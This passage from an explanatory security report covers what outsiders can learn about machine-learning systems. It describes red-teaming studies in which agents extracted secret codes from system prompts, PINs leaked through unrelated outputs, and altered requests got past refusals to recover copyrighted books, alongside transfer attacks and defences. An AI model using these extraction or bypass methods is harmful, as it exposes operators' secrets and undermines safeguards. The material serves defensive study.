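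By these figures, a single log entry showing that the weak model was used raises the odds that the request was about self-harm by a factor of only about 1.4. But a log contains many entries for each person. Chen tried to distinguish people who often asked medical questions from people who never did, using only how many of each person's first 20 requests went to the strong model. Given one person from each group, the method correctly picked out the one who asked medical questions 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was below the 75% target Chen had set in advance, and the language model used to identify the medical questions had made too many mistakes to pass Chen's quality check. With a router that sorts requests by subject, the method was right 92% of the time, though Chen considers that figure an upper estimate.

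#### Which products keep the record

Chen surveyed the documentation of eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six can record the model and caller for each request without recording its content: OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Kong, Cloudflare, Helicone and AWS. OpenRouter and LiteLLM do so by default. In an OpenRouter organisation, every member can see which models the other members used, and when. Five products also return or record the router's decision in a separate field: OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock's prompt routing and Not Diamond.

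Hiding the detailed log from most staff would not help much. The 71% result used only a total that a bill might show, and on a similar split of the data, using the full log raised the success rate only from 72% to 74%.

#### What it costs to close

A team can adjust the router so that each sensitive topic reaches the strong model as often as other requests of the same length. On a standard benchmark, this lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the adjustment needs accurate topic labels, and with a lightweight classifier about half of the gap between medical and other requests remained. Even with perfect labels, Chen could pick out the frequent medical askers 60% of the time. Keeping one model for a whole conversation barely helped. Giving each user a fixed model also brought the figure down to 60%, but it prevented the router from reserving the strong model for the hardest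 requests.

A team may want to check first whether its router is useful enough to keep. On the benchmark, RouteLLM was 1.3 points *less* accurate than choosing models at random for the same share of requests, and random choices reveal nothing about the topic. The other router was 1.1 points better than random. Sending everything to the strong model would also stop the leak, but would cost $3.29 per thousand requests instead of $2.12 with RouteLLM. A team that keeps its router can delete the routing records once the bills are settled, which limits what anyone who later breaks in or obtains a court order can learn.

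## What does a model's own text reveal about its instructions, its training data and itself?

Suppose the bank's API returns only the chatbot's answer, without scores, token counts or a model name. Outsiders can still ask the chatbot questions and study what it writes. Researchers have used text alone to recover secrets from system prompts and nearly complete books from training data, and to make rough estimates of a model's size. Competitors can also train their own models on the answers.

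### Why a system prompt can't keep a secret

A model receives the operator's system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens. Markers identify the system prompt, but nothing in the architecture stops the model from copying it into its answer. Developers train models to follow the operator over the user when their instructions conflict, an order of priority known as the *instruction hierarchy*. Like any learned behavior, following this priority can fail on requests that differ from the training examples.

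Suppose the bank's prompt mentions a discount that the chatbot may offer only to customers who threaten to leave. The chatbot will probably refuse to answer a customer who asks outright about secret discounts, but it may reveal this one, along with the rest of the prompt, when asked to do a harmless-looking task that involves its instructions.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested how often models can be made to reveal a secret in their system prompt. Their study, named Nevan, covered 363 models that the gateway OpenRouter offered in October 2026. Each model got the same system prompt, with a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered much of the time by a researcher, then tried to make the model write out the code. An attempt counted as a success only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

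The agent got the code from 296 models and failed with 50. It couldn't test the other 17, some because they produced only sound. It therefore succeeded with 82% of the whole list and 86% of the models it could test. A few approaches prepared in advance worked on 234 models, mostly with a single message. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and got the code from 59 more. Most of the successful requests asked the model to rework its instructions in some way, often in another language, and never mentioned revealing anything.

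| Company | Some models that gave up the code | Some models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.7 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, V4.1 Flash | None |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | None |

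The newest models from the big American companies were best at keeping the code secret, although GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 revealed it and the older GPT-5 did not. The models that never revealed the code were also tested the most. In the last stage, the researcher and the agent held about 2,700 more conversations and got the code from only one more model. This is decent evidence that the instruction hierarchy works better in these models, but someone may still find a request that defeats it.

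One success was enough to count towards the 82%, however many attempts came before it, so the figure is not the success rate of a typical attempt. The code also had no meaning. A model might be less likely to reveal something that the prompt called a database password, but Serpa and colleagues did not test this. Real prompts do leak, though. Serpa and colleagues point to public GitHub collections of the system prompts of more than 30 commercial AI products, including the programming tools Cursor and Replit.

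### Secrets that affect unrelated answers

A secret in the prompt can leak even if the model never writes it. Everything in the prompt slightly changes the probability of every token that follows, so a secret also affects answers unrelated to it.

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, an open model, and told the model not to reveal it. They then asked for ten random even numbers. An attacker who has the model's weights can insert any candidate PIN s into the same prompt and calculate how probable the observed list y would have been. If ℓ(y; s) is the average log-probability per token, the best guess after n lists is the s that gives the largest value of:

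ℓ(y₁; s) + ℓ(y₂; s) + … + ℓ(yₙ; s)

Suppose the lists score −1.90 on average with the true PIN and −1.93 with a wrong one. Random variation could easily hide such a small difference on a single list, but over many lists the variation tends to cancel out while the difference adds up.

In the simplest test, the attacker had to work out from one list which of four PINs, if any, was in the prompt. The method was right 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was still right more than 73% of the time after the researchers removed every list that contained the PIN or something close to it. With about 20 lists for each PIN, the method's first choice among all 10,000 possibilities was correct for 24 of 50 PINs, and the correct PIN was among its top five choices for 36.

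This attack requires much more access than a chatbot's customers normally have. The attacker must have the weights of the model that wrote the lists and know, at least approximately, the format of the secret and the wording around it. Scoring the lists with a different model worked far less well, so a company that runs an unmodified open model is more exposed than one whose weights are private. Results also varied between models. In a small test with six PINs per model, the method recovered one PIN from Phi-3.5-Mini and none from OLMo-2-7B. Nobody has shown that it works on a long API key, which has far more possible values than a PIN.

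Stricter instructions reduced the leak but did not stop it. In a separate run, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 50.4% with an instruction to act as if the password did not exist, and to 44.0% with a warning of an audit for leaks.

When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for made-up identifiers in the style of an API, about 56% of the answers contained the PIN, which they had not asked for. This side result is a more immediate concern because an ordinary user could have read the PIN without the weights or any calculation.

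### What belongs in a system prompt

A team should write its system prompt assuming that customers will read it. Passwords and keys belong in the software around the model. That software can use a key to fetch a record without showing the key to the model.

The same is true of access rules. If the bank's prompt tells the chatbot to show account details only to their owner, anyone who gets the model to ignore this rule can see other people's accounts. The model can't reveal those accounts if the software checks who has logged in and gives it only that customer's records. Neither measure hides the rest of the prompt, such as the discount, so the bank has to decide whether it could accept that becoming public. A customer might also trick the model into misusing a record that it does need.

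An output filter can search each answer for known secrets before the customer sees it. This catches exact copies but can miss a secret that the model has translated, encoded or spread over several answers. It would not affect the statistical attack. A second language model can look for less obvious leaks, but Serpa and colleagues advise against letting such a model make important decisions alone.

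### How models memorise text

If training makes a passage probable enough, the model can write it out when given the opening words. Researchers call storing the passage in the weights *memorisation* and getting the model to write it out *extraction*.

The probability of reproducing a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For 50 tokens, a small difference in each one matters a great deal:

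0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

Repeated text is most at risk because each copy in the training data makes the model more likely to reproduce it. If a customer wrote to the bank 40 times with the same signature, the phone number in it appears 40 times in the training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research that found extraction increases with the number of copies and the size of the model.

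The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it writes the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 English words, so a chance match is very unlikely. A test may need many attempts, because the model picks its words partly at random. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) warns that for many works, a tester may get hundreds of answers that are not copies for each exact copy of 50 tokens.

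A match also isn't evidence of memorisation if the prompt contained the answer. A chatbot will repeat the first line of a Harry Potter book when a user types the line and asks for it back, and it will do the same with a sentence written yesterday. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore argues for running the same test on similar text that was not in the training data. Only the difference between the two results is evidence of memorisation.

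### From ChatGPT in 2023 to whole books

Chatbots are harder to test than raw language models because developers have trained them to hold a conversation instead of continuing any text they get. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues found a prompt that eventually made ChatGPT abandon its usual style. Most of what followed was nonsense, but a small part came word for word from its training data, which showed that training it as a chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that summarises the work, ChatGPT produced training data 150 times more often under this attack than in normal use.

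Later chatbots had more protection, but researchers still got much longer passages out of them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book and had it continue, piece by piece, until it refused or reached the end. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 went along with this straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one got through. The results for the first Harry Potter book were:

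| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The score counts only long stretches of nearly identical text, so chance matches can't explain it. But Harry Potter is an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that an open model was already known to have memorised, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the table is a poor guide to which company protects its data best. All four models are now old, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers notified the companies.

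### The dispute over fine-tuning

Many providers let customers fine-tune a model, which can undo some of the protection against reproducing training data. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave the models summaries of 81 other books. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of these books, and that the longest verbatim passage exceeded 460 words.

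In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026), who also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text but rejects the 85–90% figure. Cooper has two main objections. The first is that the score counts any match of five or more words, anywhere in the book, and adds up the matches from 100 attempts at every passage. The second is that the summary in a prompt can supply the words being matched. If it mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk to the marsh, a good model could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised the book. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single answer matched its own passage for more than 20 words in a row.

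The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* breaks down its matches by length, and the results largely support Cooper. Models fine-tuned on a different author's books covered 48.5% of the test books on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or less than 3% of the text, were in matches of 50 words or more. However, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of the children's novel *Coraline* in matches of that length, which neither chance nor a summary could plausibly explain. The current version also compares the test books with unrelated ones to estimate how many matches occur by chance, but this doesn't answer the objection about the summaries. Answering it would require running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training.

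The method makes little sense as a way to steal a book, because an attacker needs the book to write the summaries. Cooper also estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book. An outsider who wanted the bank's complaint letters would have nothing to summarise. The method is more useful to someone who already owns a text and wants to show that a model contains it. Cooper wrote the critique because people preparing copyright lawsuits had asked about the paper.

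### Deduplication and output filters

*Deduplication*, the removal of repeated passages before training, addresses the main cause of memorisation. The bank could keep one copy of each standard letter and strip the signatures from emails. A program that looks only for identical passages will miss copies with a changed date or name. Deduplication cannot help a model that is already trained, and a model can memorise a text that appears only once in its training data. Liu, Evans and Xiong, who proposed the measure of extraction risk described earlier, class deduplication and output filtering as heuristic defences, which often help but guarantee nothing.

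An output filter compares each answer with a collection of protected texts and blocks the answer if it finds a match. Google uses one with Gemini, and it lowered some of Gemini's scores in the fine-tuning study. A filter can miss slightly altered copies, and it can't recognise a text that isn't in the collection. If the protected texts are private, the collection is another copy that the team has to protect.

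The filter's messages can also reveal information. When Gemini's filter stopped an answer, the API returned the book's title and the position of the match, which revealed more than a plain refusal would have. This showed the researchers that Google's system recognised the book. They concluded that Google keeps copies of such books for its filter, though a list of digital fingerprints might be enough.

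### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

A model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened the way it can work out a sum, so it has to store that fact in its weights. Larger models have room for more facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this to estimate a model's parameter count from its text alone.

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, of which 1,311 remained after the removal of ambiguous ones. The easy levels ask about well-known facts, and the hardest ask about things such as the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Li put the questions to 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

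A = 0.159 · log₁₀(N) + 0.242

A is the share of correct answers, averaged over the seven levels, and N is the number of parameters in billions. (Li's published estimates imply the 0.242.) Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a secret model, an outsider measures A and solves for N. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, so:

N = 10^((0.686 − 0.242) / 0.159) ≈ 620 billion

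To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three. Some were much worse. Li estimated 490 billion parameters for a model with 70 billion, and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Li therefore gives every estimate a range, from about a third to about three times its value, which should contain the true size 90% of the time.

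For GPT-4, the range is roughly 190 billion to 2 trillion parameters. The 1.8 trillion figure from Nvidia's slides falls within it, but so do many others. For GPT-4o, the formula gives about 390 billion, while the earlier estimate from the same line of work was 720 billion. Li no longer subtracts points for wrong answers, and the choice of penalty can change an estimate by a factor of two or three.

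Refusals also cause errors. If a cautious model declines questions it could have answered correctly and its score falls by five points, its estimated size halves. This is probably why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, while the estimate for the older Claude Opus 4.5 is 892 billion. Li treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. The estimates for the largest models are also uncertain, because only two of the open models had more than a trillion parameters. Li puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

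Asking a model about obscure facts is a poor way to learn its exact size, but it is cheap and hard to prevent. Ellis and colleagues, comparing this method with NightVision, note that it needs neither probabilities nor response times. The same questions can also help identify a base model, since two models that give the same *wrong* answers about obscure facts are probably related. A provider could make its model refuse obscure questions, but that would make it less useful to customers.

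### Distillation and hidden reasoning

A competitor may care less about a model's size than about what it can do. To distil a model, the competitor sends it a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains a smaller "student" model to write the same text. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the training reduces:

− Σ_t log P_student(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that another model wrote the examples. The competitor never sees the original weights, and doesn't need to.

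Reasoning is much better training material than an answer alone. If a customer asks the bank's chatbot how much they can borrow, the answer may be a single amount, but the reasoning shows which income the model counted, which debts it subtracted and how it noticed a mistake. A student model can learn to take the same steps. This is one reason several providers hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary.

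Hiding the reasoning also means that customers pay for tokens they can't read, and that they can't check how the model reached its answer. A competitor can still train on the answers, or ask the model to explain its work in the answer itself. A summary of the reasoning is safer to show than the full text, but it may still contain the most useful steps.

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

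In the September 2026 joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. They also said that DeepSeek particularly targeted reasoning abilities and that some campaigns included methods for extracting the models' reasoning.

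The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the scale and to access that broke the American companies' terms of use. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and said Beijing takes the protection of intellectual property seriously.

According to the agencies, companies that distil on this scale develop their models much faster and spend less on training them. The amount of distilled text alone doesn't show how much it helped. A few billion tokens is little compared with the trillions used in a model's basic training, but the later stages, which teach a model to reason and follow instructions, use far less data. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the distilled text, and no such comparison of these companies' models is public.

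### Watching for suspicious queries

A single request made for distillation looks like any other, so providers look for patterns across many requests. Signs include thousands of prompts built from the same template, unusually even coverage of many subjects, and groups of accounts that share payment details or become active at the same time. The same monitoring would probably have caught the 5,179 altered requests to GPT-4.1.

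Large campaigns try to avoid this. The NSA, CISA and the FBI describe companies that spread their requests over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers, and automatically switch to another route when one is blocked. Some of these intermediaries hide who the user is, so no single provider sees the whole pattern. Stricter limits catch more of a campaign but also block honest customers who send many similar requests, such as a company summarising thousands of contracts.

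Monitoring does little to stop the smaller attacks. Many of the models in the Nevan study revealed their code after one message, and Li's method needs about 1,300 short factual questions, which an attacker could spread over a week.

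## How much does the knowledge help an attacker, and does secrecy work?

Much security advice rests on the assumption that a team's model is easier to attack if the attacker knows which base model the team used or what data it trained on. Researchers have tested this mainly for evasion attacks, and success rates ranged from almost zero to almost 100%, depending largely on how much the team had changed the base model.

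### Why an attack on one model works on another

Suppose an attacker alters a picture until a surrogate model misclassifies it. If the real target misclassifies it too, the attack has *transferred*. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) explains what transfer depends on.

A model's *loss* is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The *gradient*, g, shows which small change to the input would raise the loss fastest, and how fast. An attacker without the target's weights can only calculate the surrogate's gradient, ĝ. If the attacker moves the input a small distance ε in that direction, the target's loss rises by about:

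ε · |g| · cos(angle between ĝ and g)

An attacker who has the target's own weights has an angle of zero and gets the full effect. An angle of 60° halves the effect, and 90° removes it. Knowing more about the target helps by making the angle smaller. The length |g| depends only on the target, so a model that is very sensitive to small input changes is easy to attack even with a poor surrogate.

The researchers trained surrogates on their own samples of handwritten digits and Android apps, and sent the targets no queries while preparing the attacks. On the digits, surrogates trained on a fifth of the samples worked about as well as those trained on all of them. Simple surrogates often beat complex ones, so copying the target's design isn't always the attacker's best choice. But these attackers started with the list of features the targets used, which is important information. In the Kaspersky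 case, the researchers had to take software apart to learn which features the target used.

### The warning about naming a base model

A fine-tuned model starts with its base's weights, so at first their gradients point the same way. Fine-tuning makes them diverge, but perhaps not by much. The NCSC therefore warns that a team may make itself more vulnerable by announcing which open model it fine-tuned, because an attacker can develop attacks using another model with the same base. It applies the same reasoning to services that run on a variant of an open language model.

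The first version of the guidance, the NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), warned such a team more bluntly that "you are helping an attacker with a transfer attack". It also noted that fine-tuning saves time and money and reduces carbon emissions, so the warning is about publicity, not fine-tuning itself. Neither version gives the size of the added risk.

### Attacks that start from the base model

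*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) tested an attack on adapted image classifiers. Teams that adapt a classifier often copy most of its layers unchanged and train only the last few. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. If an attacker alters picture A so that the last copied layer produces the same numbers as it does for picture B, the later layers will give both pictures the same label, however the team trained them.

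In practice the match is never perfect, because the changes have to be too small for a person to notice. The researchers looked for the altered picture x′ that minimises:

distance between T(x′) and T(B), with x′ close to A

T stands for the base model's calculation up to the chosen layer. They tried this on four classifiers without using the classifiers' own weights.

| Task | Layers copied unchanged | Attacker gets a chosen wrong answer | Attacker gets any wrong answer |
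|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The number of copied layers clearly matters, but it may not explain the whole pattern, because the tasks differ in other ways too and the researchers allowed larger changes to some pictures than to others. The attacker also needs to know roughly where the copying stopped. On the face model, aiming at layer 13 or later worked at least 88.4% of the time, but aiming at layer 10 worked about 1%.

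A small team may not have enough data to use retraining every layer as a defence. With 90 pictures per person, the face model was 98.6% accurate when the team trained only the last layer and 75.9% when it trained them all.

Later studies are less reassuring about retraining. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public base models and attacked each with surrogates built from the same base, testing about 20,000 pairs. Surrogates did much worse against classifiers whose makers had retrained all the weights. But a cruder attack worked well whether or not all the weights had been retrained. It used only the base model, and altered a picture to move the model's internal values for it as far as possible from the originals. This attack only had to cause some error, which is easier than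 causing a chosen one.

The researchers conclude that having the base model's weights helps an attacker at least as much as knowing everything about the target's training except its weights. Their test supports only a narrower claim, that training details add little once an attacker has the base, because the attacker who knew "everything else" also used surrogates built from the same base. The test doesn't measure how much those details help an attacker without the base. The claim that the crude attack beats query-based methods is also weak, because those methods had only 10 queries per picture and normally need thousands.

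In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four public speech-recognition models on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then added faint noise to recordings, using only the public versions to design it. The noise raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words relative to the number actually spoken) from 16.4% to 92.6%. The weakness persisted after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. The noise ruined the transcript but did not make the model write words of the attacker's choice. The main comparison has no attacker who starts from the wrong base model, so it measures how much damage an informed attacker can do, but not how much of that damage depends on knowing the base.

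*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) reports the same kind of transfer for models that read brain signals. An attacker with a public base model and a few labelled recordings of the same task did better than attackers with only the base model.

All these experiments used images, speech or brain signals. Comparable measurements are hard to find for text classifiers or chatbots fine-tuned from public language models, so the warning about language models is based mostly on analogy.

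### What each fact is worth

To measure how much a single fact helps an attacker, researchers have to change one thing at a time. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, did this with 60 detectors of fake pictures, covering every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on faces) and five sets of training data. For each detector, they altered 2,000 fake pictures so that it would classify them as genuine, then tested the altered pictures on the other 59.

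The experiments used two attack methods: AutoAttack, a standard package, and a method that looked for changes that still worked after small rotations, shifts and added noise. With everything else held equal, AutoAttack's success rate was 22 percentage points higher when the surrogate and target had the same architecture. Using the same pretraining added 9 points, and using the same training data added only 3. With the second method, the same pretraining added 21 points, the same training data 19 and the same architecture 13. How much a fact helps an attacker therefore depends on the attack as well as on the target.

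The table puts these figures beside the other kinds of knowledge an attacker might have.

| What the attacker knows | Measured gain for evasion | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | Success from about 1% to 96% at forcing a chosen answer (Wang and colleagues) | The same attack from a wrong base |
| The exact architecture | 13 to 22 points (Mamede and colleagues) | Tests on other kinds of model |
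| Only the broad type of architecture | 4 to 7 points (Mamede and colleagues) | Tests on other kinds of model |
| The kind of pretraining | 9 to 21 points (Mamede and colleagues) | The gain from sharing exactly the same starting weights |
| The training data | 3 to 19 points (Mamede and colleagues) | The gain from knowing only the data's name or source |
| Exact scores | No figure on this scale | The same attack with and without scores |
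| A live secret | No figure on this scale | A success rate means little here, because the key simply works until someone revokes it |

Scores clearly helped the attackers in the Cylance and Proofpoint cases, but nobody repeated those attacks without scores to measure how much. A live secret can help an attacker more than everything else in the table if it gives access to the store that holds the weights. Mamede and colleagues found that attackers with a detector's own weights succeeded more than 99% of the time on average, while attackers with an average surrogate succeeded 7% or 20% of the time, depending on the method.

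### The case against relying on secrecy

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but it can't easily replace a machine that thousands of soldiers use. Security engineers now apply *Kerckhoffs's principle* to systems in general and assume that the attacker knows how they work. For a machine-learning team, that means assuming the attacker knows the architecture, the base model and the training method.

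One reason to assume this is that the base model is often easy to identify. Wang and colleagues did it with a handful of pictures, each designed to make one candidate base's second-to-last layer output only zeros. If the target came from that base and its makers had retrained only the last layer, the picture contributed nothing to the answer, and the target gave every class nearly the same score. The researchers measured how unequal the scores were on a scale from 0 to 1. For all seven models they tested, the right base gave at most 0.058 and a wrong one at least 0.443. The method could also tell apart two releases of the same Google model. It failed on models with more retrained layers, and it needs the scores, so a service that returns only a label would block it. Configuration files, token counts and shared wrong answers can also help identify a base.

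The attacker may not need to identify the base at all. Mamede and colleagues also tested surrogates that had neither the target's architecture nor its full training data. For 64% of the fake pictures, at least one altered version fooled the target. This is an upper limit because the researchers made at least 60 altered versions of each picture and checked afterwards whether any had worked. A real attacker would have to submit them one after another, and some of the surrogates shared the target's pretraining. Still, the result is bad for a team that relies on keeping its architecture secret. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that pictures altered with the help of several public CLIP models, which match images to captions, also misled closed models in commercial use. The paper suggests that the changes affect concepts that many vision models share, rather than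 the quirks of one model.

Secrecy can also keep a team from noticing that its own defence is weak. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against evasion that a leading conference had just accepted. They designed attacks around how each defence worked and broke six completely and one partly.

Nafez and colleagues reported a similar problem in their own work. Their first defence trained the speech models on noise designed against the public base. For three models in Polish and Portuguese, this kept the word error rate to about 23% on average against an attacker who knew only the base. The error rate rose to about 57% against an attacker who also knew the defence and used it to train a surrogate on different data. An improved version of the defence brought this down to 43%, compared with 16% on clean recordings. If the researchers had assumed that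 nobody would learn about the defence, they would have reported only the 23%.

### What secrecy is still good for

Kerckhoffs distinguished what must stay secret from what can stay secret but doesn't have to, and he did not say that armies should publish everything. Leaked weights help an attacker far more than a leaked description does, and the gap between 99% and 7% or 20% is the best argument for guarding the weights.

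Weights are awkward to use as a secret key, though, because retraining is slow and a new model from the same base may share the old one's weaknesses. The attacker who beat the first speech defence never saw the target's weights or training data. They followed the same training recipe with other data and got a model similar enough for the attack to work.

Hiding lesser facts can still make an attack harder. An attacker who has to try 60 versions of a picture is easier to notice than one who needs only one, and some attackers will give up or pick another target. Removing the logit bias from an API, for example, made it far more expensive to estimate a model's hidden dimension. Hiding a fact is most worthwhile when leaving it out has no downside, as with a base model's version number on a conference slide.

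A team can keep the base model's name secret and still test its own model as if everyone knew it. For a fine-tuned classifier, that means attacking it before release with inputs prepared on the public base model. If the attacks work, the team has to fix the model or add another check behind it, because keeping the name secret won't be enough.

### What openness buys

Outsiders find faults that a team misses, but only if they have something to test. Mamede and colleagues released all 240,000 of their altered pictures and the settings of every detector. Someone trying to get a fake past a detector can use the pictures, but developers can also test their detectors on them and fix any weaknesses they find first.

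Published details also let other scientists repeat a result. Readers can see the flaw in the comparison by Arakelyan and colleagues only because they described how they built their surrogates. If a team reports a detector's accuracy without its data or method, readers can't check the number.

Openness also helps people who don't work with the model directly. An author may want to know whether a company trained on their books, and a hospital may want to know whether a newly found flaw in a base model affects a product it bought. If suppliers withhold every such fact for security reasons, neither can find out. The NCSC also encourages teams to share what they learn after an attack, because this tends to improve security across the industry.

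Security is only one of the many reasons companies have to stay silent. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose, reported in December 2025 that the average had fallen from 58 to about 40 in a year. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean every company became more secretive. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can answer most of the questions and stay in business.

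### What the law requires companies to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and companies have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The European Commission can enforce the requirement from August 2, 2026. Under the Commission's template, companies give the main datasets, the rough amount of each kind of data, and the websites that supplied the most scraped text, but they don't have to list every document.

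The Act requires a provider to document its model's architecture, size and training process, but not to publish that documentation. Regulators can get it on request, and companies that build on the model get a shorter version. The public summary therefore leaves out most of the facts that would help an attacker build a surrogate.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers where the data came from, roughly how much there was, when the developer collected it, and whether it included personal information or copyrighted, purchased or synthetic material. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces developers to give away trade secrets. That argument is about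 competitors, and information can be valuable to a competitor without helping an attacker much.

The table sorts the main items by how they might help an attacker. The ratings are judgements based on the experiments above, because studies measuring the effect of these summaries are hard to find.

| Published item | Likely value to an attacker |
|---|---|
| Whether the data is copyrighted, licensed or purchased | Almost none |
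| Whether it includes personal information | Very low, though it may make the model a more tempting target |
| Rough amount of data and dates of collection | Very low, though dates can rule out some records in a membership test |
| Main websites scraped | Low for evasion. Someone could try to plant text on those sites before the next collection |
| Names of public datasets | Low for a huge general model, higher for a small specialised one, whose training data an attacker could download to build a surrogate |

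Neither law makes a company publish its weights, passwords, decision thresholds or individual training records. The California law can also apply to fine-tuning that materially changes what a system does, so the bank might have to post a summary if it offered its chatbot to Californians. The bank could write that it used customers' letters containing personal information, collected in 2025, without quoting the letters or naming their source file.

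## How does a team audit what it discloses and decide what to close first?

A team audits its disclosures by searching for everything outsiders can learn about its system, then deciding what to do about each item. A small team can do a useful audit in about four working days.

A hypothetical firm of 14 people sells a document-fraud classifier. Lenders and letting agents upload a payslip or bank statement, and the classifier predicts whether someone has altered it. The firm fine-tuned an open image model on customers' genuine documents and on forgeries its staff made. Its most likely attackers are people with fake payslips, but a competitor might want to copy the classifier, and a thief might want the genuine documents.

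### Half a day: list the channels

The firm starts by writing down every disclosure channel and the name of one person who answers for it.

| Channel | Owner |
|---|---|
| Talks, papers, job advertisements and sales material | Head of sales |
| Code, including old and personal repositories | Lead engineer |
| Website and public demo | Web developer |
| Model files and datasets, including retired ones | Machine-learning engineer |
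| Customer API and its error messages | API engineer |
| Logs and monitoring services | Operations engineer |
| Resellers, suppliers and customers' case studies | Account manager |

The owner doesn't have to fix every problem but must know what information leaves through the channel. If the owner is listed as "engineering" rather than a specific person, probably nobody is checking.

Some items are easy to forget. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) advises companies to track prompts, user feedback, logs and their own assessments of how a system fails, as well as models and data. For this firm, the internal list of forgeries that the classifier misses is about the most useful document a forger could get.

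An audit can also miss what resellers disclose. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, guidance for security reviews at Microsoft, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) ask which partners can reach a model, whether they can build their own service on it, and how quickly the company could cut them off. One of the firm's resellers runs its own website on the firm's API, so the firm has to check that site to find out what it shows visitors.

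### Two days: look from outside

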